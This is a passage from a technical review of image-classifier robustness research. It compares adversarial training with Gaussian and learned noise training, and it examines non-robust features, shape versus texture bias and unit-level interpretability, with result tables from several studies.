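| All 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

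Adversarial training with a radius of only 0.01 raises accuracy under Gaussian noise by 12 points. Above 0.1, the accuracy gains on noise level off while the losses on contrast grow, so average accuracy falls. Kireev and colleagues chose the radius using the test corruptions themselves, which could overstate the benefit of adversarial training. As a check, they chose it again using four other corruptions, and the final accuracies did not change.

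The gains nearly disappear on ImageNet-100, where L∞ training raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 47.7% and L2 training raised it to 48.4%. The L2-trained network was 0.8 points less accurate than the standard one at the lowest severity and 2.5 points more accurate at the highest. An average gain of less than one point is weak evidence of improvement without repeated training runs.

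### Why a penalty on the gradient is not enough

For very small changes, both methods amount to making the network's gradients shorter. Let ∇L be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Under a small L2 limit, the adversary's best change raises the loss to about

L + ε‖∇L‖.

Under weak noise, the linear effects of δ cancel on average, and the average loss is about

L + (σ²/2) · (the sum of the second derivatives of L over all pixel values).

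In a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the scores are linear in the pixels near almost every image. The second derivatives of the loss then depend on the squared gradients of the scores, so reducing the second derivatives also shrinks the gradients.

Gradient regularization directly penalizes the size of ∇L. Kireev and colleagues tuned the strength of this penalty and found that it worked less well than the other two methods, which suggests that small gradients don't explain the whole benefit of those methods.

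| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Gaussian noise | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1% | 47.1% | 74.6% |
| Gradient regularization | 93.4% | 67.6% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5% | 87.8% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training, L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 83.4% |

Gradient regularization lowers clean accuracy about as much as adversarial training does, but its gain under Gaussian noise is little more than half as large. Kireev and colleagues conclude that gradient regularization cannot explain the gains from either adversarial training or noise training. This is expected for noise training, because noise of length 2.77 is far too large for an approximation based on very small changes.

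The failure at a radius of 0.1 is more surprising. It may happen because the cross-entropy loss is almost flat where the network is very confident. At such an image, ∇L is close to zero even if the scores change steeply, so the penalty has little effect. Adversarial training uses only the direction of ∇L and moves the image the full distance of 0.1, to a point where the loss may be much higher. Kireev and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require measuring the gradients of the scores in both networks.

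### Tuned noise and learned noise

Earlier studies had found that noise training helped little against other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues obtained much better results on ImageNet by fine-tuning a ResNet-50 that already worked well on clean photographs, adding noise to half of each batch. Training from random weights worked less well. The best standard deviation (σ) for the noise was about 0.5, stronger than any Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Drawing σ from ImageNet-C's five levels instead gave higher accuracy under Gaussian noise (67% against 58%) but lower accuracy on the 12 corruptions outside the noise group (45.2% against 47.1%).

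They then replaced Gaussian noise with noise from a small second network, the generator:

1. The generator starts from Gaussian noise and applies the same learned function at every pixel, so the noise in one pixel remains independent of the noise in the others.
2. The program scales the noise to an L2 length of 135, about the length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping, and adds it to the images.
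3. Training alternates between the generator, whose updates raise the loss, and the classifier, whose updates lower it.
4. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% receives noise from the current generator and 20% from earlier ones. A new generator starts from random weights after every third of a pass through the data.

This method lies between the other two, because the adversary chooses a distribution of noise instead of a separate change for each image.

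| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Median length of Gaussian noise causing an error | The same for learned noise | Accuracy under Gaussian noise | Accuracy on the 12 other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.0 | 15.7 | 29% | 42.3% |
| Trained on noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 74.8 | 31.8 | 58% | 47.1% |
| Trained on learned noise | 76.0% | 136.7 | 95.4 | 65% | 47.7% |

Learned noise fools the standard network at less than half the length that Gaussian noise needs. For a linear classifier, independent noise of a given length would have nearly the same effect whatever its distribution. The learned noise must therefore be more effective because the network is nonlinear or because the generator makes the three color values within each pixel depend on one another, which its design allows.

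A network trained on learned noise withstands Gaussian noise of nearly twice the length that a network trained on Gaussian noise does. But on corruptions other than noise, learned noise adds only 0.6 points, so training on Gaussian noise with a well-chosen σ provides most of the benefit there.

Training the classifier against a noise generator seems to matter less than the variety of the noise. When Rusak and colleagues trained a classifier on random draws from the learned distributions, it scored 51.1% over all 15 corruptions, the same as with the full method. Leaving out the noise from earlier generators lowered the score to 48.9%.

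### What each method gains, loses and costs

Kireev and colleagues' results for individual corruptions on CIFAR-10-C give the fairest comparison, because they tuned the main setting of every method in the same way.

| ResNet-18 | Standard | Noise on every image | Noise on half the images | Adversarial training, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 83.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 76.0% | 79.3% | 77.2% |
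| Motion blur | 79.1% | 72.0% | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| Defocus blur | 83.8% | 78.8% | 86.5% | 87.1% |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 88.6% | 89.8% | 90.2% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 71.5% | 78.7% | 77.5% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 58.4% | 66.3% | 63.5% |

Adversarial training outperforms training with noise on every image for all corruptions in the table except Gaussian noise. Its advantage on corruptions other than noise mostly disappears when noise training leaves half of the images clean. The network trained this way is within a point of the adversarially trained one on motion blur, defocus blur and JPEG compression, and slightly better on glass blur. Both still lose accuracy on fog and contrast. Much of the apparent superiority of adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C therefore comes from comparing it with a poor recipe for noise training.

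Training on noise protects much less against an adversary. Rusak and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks with very small changes to the images, up to an L2 norm of about 0.12 or an L∞ norm of 0.001.

| ResNet-50 | Clean images | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Trained on noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

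Adversarial training lowers this network's score on clean images by about 15 points, while noise training does not lower it. Across ImageNet-C, the noise-trained network scores 49.4%, about 10 points above the standard network, while the adversarially trained network scores about 10 points below the standard one.

Noise training is also faster than adversarial training, because drawing random numbers takes almost no time compared with the extra passes through the network that an attack needs. Even with a single-step attack, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took Kireev and colleagues 1.3 hours, compared with 0.8 hours for standard training. On ImageNet-100, the times were 5.8 and 3.9 hours.

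### Does an oversized radius explain the ImageNet losses?

Kireev and colleagues point out that earlier studies used existing adversarially trained networks without tuning the radius for corruptions. On ImageNet-100, Kireev and colleagues tried L2 radii from 0.02 to 0.2 and found that 0.05 or 0.1 worked best. Chen and colleagues' radius of 3 is at least 30 times as large. Such a large radius could well explain why adversarially trained ImageNet networks have low average accuracy on corrupted images.

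An oversized training radius is a poor explanation for the reversals under Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10-C, a network trained with a radius of 1, ten times the best value, still beats the standard network by 31 points under Gaussian noise. It scores between 71% and 82% on every corruption except fog and contrast. An oversized radius therefore seems to lower accuracy on nearly everything, with little extra loss under noise. Chen and colleagues still found reversals when they tested only images that both networks classify correctly when clean, a restriction that largely removes such a general loss.

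Nandy and colleagues' network with a radius of 3 provides more direct evidence. Recomputing its batch normalization statistics, without changing the radius, made it perform far better than the standard network under noise. AlexNet also performed better under noise when Chen and colleagues trained it with this radius.

A large radius might still make a network depend more on its stored statistics. Tests on CIFAR-10-C would not show this, because its noise is much weaker. Training the same ResNet-50 at radii from 0.1 to 3 and testing each version with stored and recomputed statistics would show whether this happens. The results on ImageNet-100 suggest that a small radius would avoid the losses but bring only small gains.

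### Noise inside the network

Both kinds of training can also disturb the activations inside a network. Kireev and colleagues applied worst-case changes to the input and several layers at once, which raised accuracy from 83.4% to 84.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 83.4% to 86.0% under Gaussian noise.

In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the activations instead. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale pictures of clothing, and recorded how one type of change to the input altered the second layer's activations. From these differences they computed a covariance matrix, which describes how strongly each activation varies and which ones vary together. They then froze the first two layers and retrained the later ones on clean images, adding Gaussian noise with this covariance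 to the second layer's activations.

The structure of the noise affected robustness even when its total variance was the same. Under an L∞ attack of 0.10, the network was 54% accurate when the noise had the full covariance from the same kind of attack. Accuracy fell to 37% when the noise kept only the variance of each activation, and to 26% when all activations had independent noise of equal variance. Stronger noise improved robustness to this attack but lowered accuracy on clean images.

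A covariance computed from Gaussian noise in the input protected against gradient-based attacks about as well as one computed from the attacks themselves. Under a weak attack (ε = 0.04), accuracy was 69% with the Gaussian covariance and 72% with the adversarial one. Under a strong attack (ε = 0.18), accuracy was 33% with the Gaussian covariance and 25% with the adversarial one.

A linear approximation suggests why the two kinds of training are interchangeable. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels, independent pixel noise with variance σ² produces activations with covariance σ²JJᵀ. The variance is largest in the directions that the early layers amplify most, which are also the directions in which an attacker can cause large changes with small pixel changes. Random noise therefore changes the activations in many of the directions that an attack exploits,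 without a search for the worst change.

Covariances from other corruptions gave less protection against attacks. Those from impulse noise and snow gave some, and the rest gave little or none. Robustness to an ordinary corruption depended mostly on using a covariance from that same corruption. Under motion blur of severity 4, for example, accuracy was 64% with a covariance computed from motion blur and about 30% with unstructured noise or no noise.

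## What the comparison shows about learned features

Standard training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, however faint, while adversarial training rewards only patterns that still predict it after the worst allowed change to the image. Researchers have described adversarially trained networks as giving up non-robust features and as recognizing objects more by shape and less by texture. There is good evidence for both descriptions, but neither predicts which networks withstand Gaussian noise.

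### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary picks the worst allowed change for every image:

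E [ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but the adversary can make this average negative. To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else predicted the label:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 image, such as a dog, and choose a class at random, such as "ship".
2. Use PGD to change the image by an L2 length of at most 0.5, so that a standard ResNet-50 classifies it as a ship.
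3. Label the altered image "ship", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on a full set of such images and test it on ordinary ones with their true labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every class was given a fixed wrong label, so all the altered dogs had the same one. A network that relied on the visible object would then have been consistently wrong on ordinary images, yet accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real ships.

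In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the features that an adversarially trained network uses. For each training image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until it produced the same response in that network's last hidden layer as the original. They then ran standard training on the rebuilt images. As a control, they repeated the procedure using a standard network's features.

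| Training images, CIFAR-10 | Training | Clean accuracy | L2 attack, ε = 0.25 | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the adversarially trained network's features | standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the standard network's features | standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

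Removing features from the data made a network fairly robust without adversarial training. But at the larger radius, its accuracy was less than a third of the adversarially trained network's, so the choice of features accounts for only part of the robustness.

Some adversarial examples do not use non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples "adversarial bugs" if they exploit blind spots in one network's weights instead of patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that such examples exist.

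They discuss random noise only briefly. They point out that work linking adversarial examples to errors on noisy inputs does not explain what causes those errors. They expect noise to affect non-robust features disproportionately. If so, adversarial training would protect against noise by removing those features.

### Why noise and adversaries harm different features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simple model to show that this need not be true. Each example in the model has one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, in 95% of cases and has the opposite sign in the rest. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution whose mean is shifted slightly toward the label. A single weak feature predicts the label poorly, but the average of many predicts it very well.

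The table below gives accuracy under noise and under an L∞ adversary for two versions of this problem. The versions differ only in the scale of the weak features, and Tsipras and colleagues use the larger scale. We calculated the accuracies ourselves, and they do not appear in that paper.

| Accuracy | 100 weak features, mean 0.03, standard deviation 0.1 | 100 weak features, mean 0.3, standard deviation 1 | One strong feature, ±1 |
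|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.9% | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.2 | 91.0% | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.6 | 68.9% | 99.5% | 90.7% |
| Adversary, ε = 0.06 | 0.1% | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Adversary, ε = 0.6 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 95.0% |

If each of d weak features has mean η and standard deviation s, their average classifies correctly with probability

Φ(√d · η / √(s² + σ²)) under noise, and Φ(√d · (η − ε) / s) under attack.

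Noise harms a feature when σ is large compared with s, the feature's spread, whereas the adversary harms it when ε is large compared with η, the feature's lean toward the label. For example, noise with σ = 0.2 swamps features with a spread of 0.1 but hardly affects features with a spread of 1, while an adversary with ε = 0.6 reverses the lean of both.

At σ = 0.6, the noise and this adversary's change both have an L2 length of about 6. The larger weak features are non-robust, yet they lose only 0.4 points to the noise, while the robust feature loses 4.3. This is because averaging over 100 weak features cancels much of their noise, but the robust feature is not averaged with others. Noise therefore harms features of small amplitude, which are not the same as non-robust features.

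The two groups overlap. For a linear feature f(x) = w · x, scaled as Ilyas and colleagues require, an L2 adversary lowers usefulness by ε‖w‖. Noise leaves the average of y · f(x) unchanged but raises the feature's variance from 1 to 1 + σ²‖w‖². If two features are equally useful, the one with the longer w is therefore more vulnerable to both the adversary and noise. Ilyas and colleagues' expectation about noise holds in that comparison, but a feature can also be non-robust because it is only weakly linked to the label. The larger weak features and the strong feature all have ‖w‖ of about 1, but the weak ones have a usefulness of only 0.29, compared with 0.90 for the strong one.

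Fine detail in photographs has a small amplitude. The overall brightness of the background may be the opposite case. It varies greatly between photographs, so pixel noise barely changes it, but it may predict the class only weakly, so a small deliberate change could make it misleading. This distinction also fits the results for the bilateral filter, which helped against noise but hardly at all against attacks.

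### When adversarial training removes the right features

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on their problem has at most 19% accuracy when the adversary can reverse the weak features. They also prove, for weak features slightly stronger than those in the table, that adversarial training makes a linear classifier stop using the weak features, leaving it with 95% accuracy. Whether this helps against noise depends on the scale of the weak features. At σ = 0.2, the strong feature alone gives 95.0% accuracy, compared with 91.0% for the small weak features and 99.8% for the larger ones.

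Adversarial training could therefore raise or lower accuracy under noise even if it always removed non-robust features. This may not be what happened on ImageNet, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were far more accurate than the standard one with recomputed batch normalization statistics.

Another model brings adversarial training and noise training closer together. Ilyas and colleagues analyze two classes whose images follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. If the features vary independently, the best classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance s². When the training program fits the distributions against an L2 adversary, the mean stays the same but the fitted variance becomes

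s²/2 + 1/λ + √(s²/λ + s⁴/4),

where λ falls as the adversary's radius grows. Training on Gaussian noise instead gives a fitted variance of s² + σ². Applied to one feature of each size from the toy problem, the two formulas give these weights:

| | Mean 0.03, standard deviation 0.1 | Mean 0.3, standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| Trained on noise, σ = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
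| Adversarially trained, 1/λ = 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

Both kinds of training cut the weight of the small feature by a factor of five or more and hardly change the weight of the large one. In this problem, an L2 adversary discourages the same features as random noise does, which would explain why protection against one carries over to the other. The result differs from that of the toy problem partly because the adversary there has an L∞ limit and can change every feature by the full limit at once. Real networks are very different from both models, but the comparison shows that the features adversarial training removes depend on the norm and the data.

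Tsipras and colleagues also tested real data by training linear classifiers on MNIST. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. Standard training on only the more predictive pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adding less predictive pixels raised its accuracy on clean images but lowered its robustness.

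### Shape and texture

Adversarial training may discourage networks from relying on texture, because texture consists largely of small local patterns. To measure whether networks rely more on shape or texture, Chen and colleagues used images that Geirhos and colleagues had published in 2019, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They left out 80 images whose shape and texture belonged to the same class and tested the networks on the other 1,200, with 16 broad classes as possible answers.

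Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue. It averaged 25% for the three standard networks and 67% for the adversarially trained ones. Each network matched one of the cues on only 669 to 877 of the images, so shape bias measures which cue a network prefers rather than how well it recognizes shapes.

Chen and colleagues therefore also removed one cue at a time. They cut photographs into 4, 16 or 64 squares and shuffled them, which destroys the overall shape but keeps most of the texture. To weaken or remove texture, they repainted photographs in random styles, reduced them to pure black and white, or filled in the object's outline to make a silhouette. Each table cell lists the standard network's number first and the adversarially trained network's second.

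| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 26% → 65% | 25% → 66% | 22% → 70% |
| Accuracy on shuffled squares | 34.6% → 16.9% | 49.7% → 31.2% | 58.0% → 34.5% |
| Accuracy on repainted images | 6.3% → 9.1% | 13.7% → 12.5% | 10.7% → 15.6% |
| Accuracy on black-and-white images | 20.1% → 35.3% | 43.5% → 44.6% | 17.0% → 53.9% |
| Accuracy on silhouettes | 7.7% → 9.3% | 10.2% → 24.1% | 4.0% → 22.3% |

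The clearest result is that all three adversarially trained networks do much worse than the standard ones on images cut into shuffled squares. They usually do better on images without normal texture. Chen and colleagues write that adversarial training helps on all three types of these images and with all three architectures, but their figures show the adversarially trained GoogLeNet doing slightly worse on repainted images. The gains vary in size, and even the best adversarially trained network misclassifies three quarters of the silhouettes.

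The black-and-white test may partly measure the effect of contrast as well as shape. Pure black and white is the highest contrast an image can have, and these adversarially trained networks fail on low-contrast images. Some of ResNet-50's 37-point gain may therefore come from stronger edges rather than the removal of texture.

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, had already found a similar shift on smaller datasets. Adversarially trained networks have lower clean accuracy, which could itself change how they respond to altered images. To control for this, Zhang and Zhu stopped training one standard ResNet-18 early, so that its clean accuracy was close to that of the adversarially trained networks. The repainted-image columns below count only images that the network classified correctly before repainting.

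| ResNet-18 | Repainted Caltech-256 | Repainted Tiny ImageNet | Caltech-256 under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.8% | 7.3% | 0% |
| Standard, stopped early | 9.8% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ radius 1 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ radius 8 | 19.8% | 18.8% | 31.2% |

Training against a weak adversary is apparently enough to reduce a network's dependence on texture. The network trained with radius 1, presumably one gray level, misclassifies 98% of attacked Caltech-256 images, but it classifies repainted ones at least as accurately as the network trained with radius 8. The gain on repainted images therefore does not depend on much adversarial robustness, and it clearly does not come from lower clean accuracy.

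Zhang and Zhu also pushed pixel values gradually toward black or white, and the adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy than the standard ones. This test has the same weakness as the black-and-white one, because it also raises contrast.

Maps of which pixels most affect a network's answer looked scattered for standard networks and followed object outlines for adversarially trained ones. Each map shows the gradient averaged over 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, a level at which standard networks already struggle. The noise could have exaggerated the difference, although gradients from the clean image reportedly led to the same conclusion.

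The slides of their talk, *Interpreting Adversarial Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, suggest that the shift may occur because PGD often changes local features. Training on the altered images would then act like data augmentation and teach the network to tolerate damage to those features. Gaussian noise also damages local features, so under this explanation adversarially trained networks should be more accurate on noisy images. It does not explain why two of Chen and colleagues' three networks scored lower.

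### What individual units detect

Chen and colleagues found that shape-biased networks contain fewer units that respond to whole objects than standard networks do, although we might expect more. They compared each channel's activation map with images in which people had outlined about 1,400 concepts, from "dog" and "sky" to "striped" and "red", and labeled the channel with the concept whose outlines overlapped most with its activations.

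After adversarial training, AlexNet had 117% more color detectors, 7% more texture detectors and 28% fewer object detectors. GoogLeNet had 102% more color detectors, 34% more texture detectors and 20% fewer object detectors. The remaining object detectors tended to respond to simpler things. AlexNet lost 30 channels for dogs and 13 for cats, but gained 40 for sky and 12 for ceilings. Its channels also became more selective, responding on average to 22.4 concepts instead of 26.1.

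A ResNet-50 trained only on repainted images, without an adversary, showed the same shift. It had a shape bias of 81%, more color and texture detectors than the standard network, and fewer object detectors. After further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it gave texture-based answers 80% of the time, and the number of object detectors rose again. The simpler units therefore seem to result from training on images whose texture is unreliable, and adversarial training is only one way to produce them.

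Chen and colleagues switched off one AlexNet channel at a time to find out what the units contribute, and counted how many shape answers and texture answers changed on the conflicting images. In the standard network, switching off a texture detector changed nearly twice as many texture answers as shape answers. In the adversarially trained network, the two counts were about equal. Chen and colleagues conclude that its units are generalists, neither strongly shape-biased nor strongly texture-biased.

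These counts don't account for how many texture and shape answers each network gave. The standard AlexNet gave 2.8 times as many texture answers as shape answers, so a unit that mattered equally to both would change 2.8 times as many texture answers. The actual ratio was nearly two, so its texture detectors mattered slightly more, per answer, to shape. The adversarially trained network gave almost twice as many shape answers as texture answers, so equal counts mean that its texture detectors mattered more, per answer, to texture. Adjusting for the number of answers reverses the apparent difference between the networks. The adjusted comparison still supports the broader finding that a unit labeled "texture" can help a network recognize shapes, probably because later layers combine many local patterns into an outline.

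A newer study, *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025), uses no human labels. It treats each ReLU as a gate that either passes a value or blocks it. The study uses a special architecture in which a separate linear network controls the gates, so each gate is open on one side of a flat surface in image space and closed on the other, and the distance from an image to that surface has an exact formula.

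The experiments used small, fully connected versions trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. After adversarial training, many of the surfaces lay farther from the images, and attacks flipped fewer gates. On MNIST, the median distance from the images to a gate's surface reached about 3.5 for some gates, but stayed below about 0.9 in the standard network. Switching off the gates with the largest distances sharply reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy, both on clean images and under attack.

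Attacks also redirected the signal differently in the two networks. Rao and colleagues measured how much the active paths for an attacked digit overlapped with those for ordinary digits of the other class. In six pairs of digits, the overlap was about 4 to 9 times smaller in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one. An attack on the standard network therefore seems to work by activating paths normally used for another digit.

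Because the surfaces in this architecture are flat, Gaussian noise flips a gate at distance d with probability Φ(−d/σ), ignoring clipping. At σ = 0.3, a gate 0.5 away flips about 5% of the time, and a gate 2 away almost never flips. Noise should therefore flip fewer gates in the adversarially trained version. By contrast, the adversarially trained convolutional network of Mądry and colleagues did worse than a standard one on noisy digits, so noisy MNIST images would be a good test of this prediction.

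### Does shape bias protect against noise?

All three of Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained networks have nearly the same shape bias, but only AlexNet gained accuracy under Gaussian noise. This suggests that shape bias alone does not protect a network against noise. It could plausibly help, because noise obscures fine texture while leaving large outlines visible, and Geirhos and colleagues found in 2019 that training on repainted photographs increased both shape bias and accuracy on corrupted images.

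This comparison cannot rule out a benefit of shape bias that some other effect of adversarial training hides. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested for such a benefit more directly in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* To increase shape bias without repainting, they converted photographs to edge maps, which are white outlines on black with no texture. They trained a ResNet-18 first on these and then on a mixture of edge maps and photographs. They trained other versions on repainted photographs, repainted edge maps, or combinations of them. All the networks correctly classified about 87% of clean images from 20 ImageNet classes.

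| Images used besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers on 100 conflicting images | Texture answers | Average accuracy on 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

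Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers, but accuracy on corrupted images fell by almost 3 points. The most accurate network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the standard one. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between shape answers and corruption accuracy is −0.14, which is practically no relationship. On Gaussian noise, the network trained on edge maps did considerably worse than the one trained on repainted photographs.

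Mummadi and colleagues found the same result when they repeated the comparison with a ResNet-18 that used batch normalization, a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a MobileNetV2. In all four, training on edge maps increased the number of shape answers and lowered average accuracy on corruptions by 0.5 to 7 points.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles protects the networks and that shape bias is a by-product. Styles from other ImageNet photographs worked almost as well as styles from paintings, so the images need not look unusual. They need to keep some natural detail, however, which may be why repainted edge maps helped less than repainted photographs. These results are strong evidence that shape bias alone does not make a network robust to corruption. But none of the networks was adversarially trained, so the experiment cannot show what part shape plays in networks that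 are.

### Features a standard network already has

A network that fails under noise may still contain features that are robust to it. Mummadi and colleagues tested this on their standard ResNet-18. For each corruption separately, they froze all the filters and retrained only the scale and shift in each normalization layer, using labeled images with that corruption.

| Standard ResNet-18 | Before retraining | After retraining |
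|---|---|---|
| Speckle noise | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.0% | 77.3% |
| Frost | 66.6% | 81.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.5% | 87.0% |
| Repainted photographs | 42.0% | 68.0% |

The change recovered about four fifths of the accuracy lost to speckle noise without altering any filters. Retraining on repainted photographs also raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400 conflicting images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that a standard network learns both shape features and features that withstand corruption, but gives both little weight.

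The gain under noise has another possible explanation. This network used group normalization, so it had no stored statistics to correct, but noise can still shift its activations through the ReLUs. Retraining the scale and shift parameters could partly undo this change as well as give more weight to useful features. Retraining the same parameters in an adversarially trained network and comparing the gain under noise would show whether adversarial training had already given the noise-resistant features more weight.
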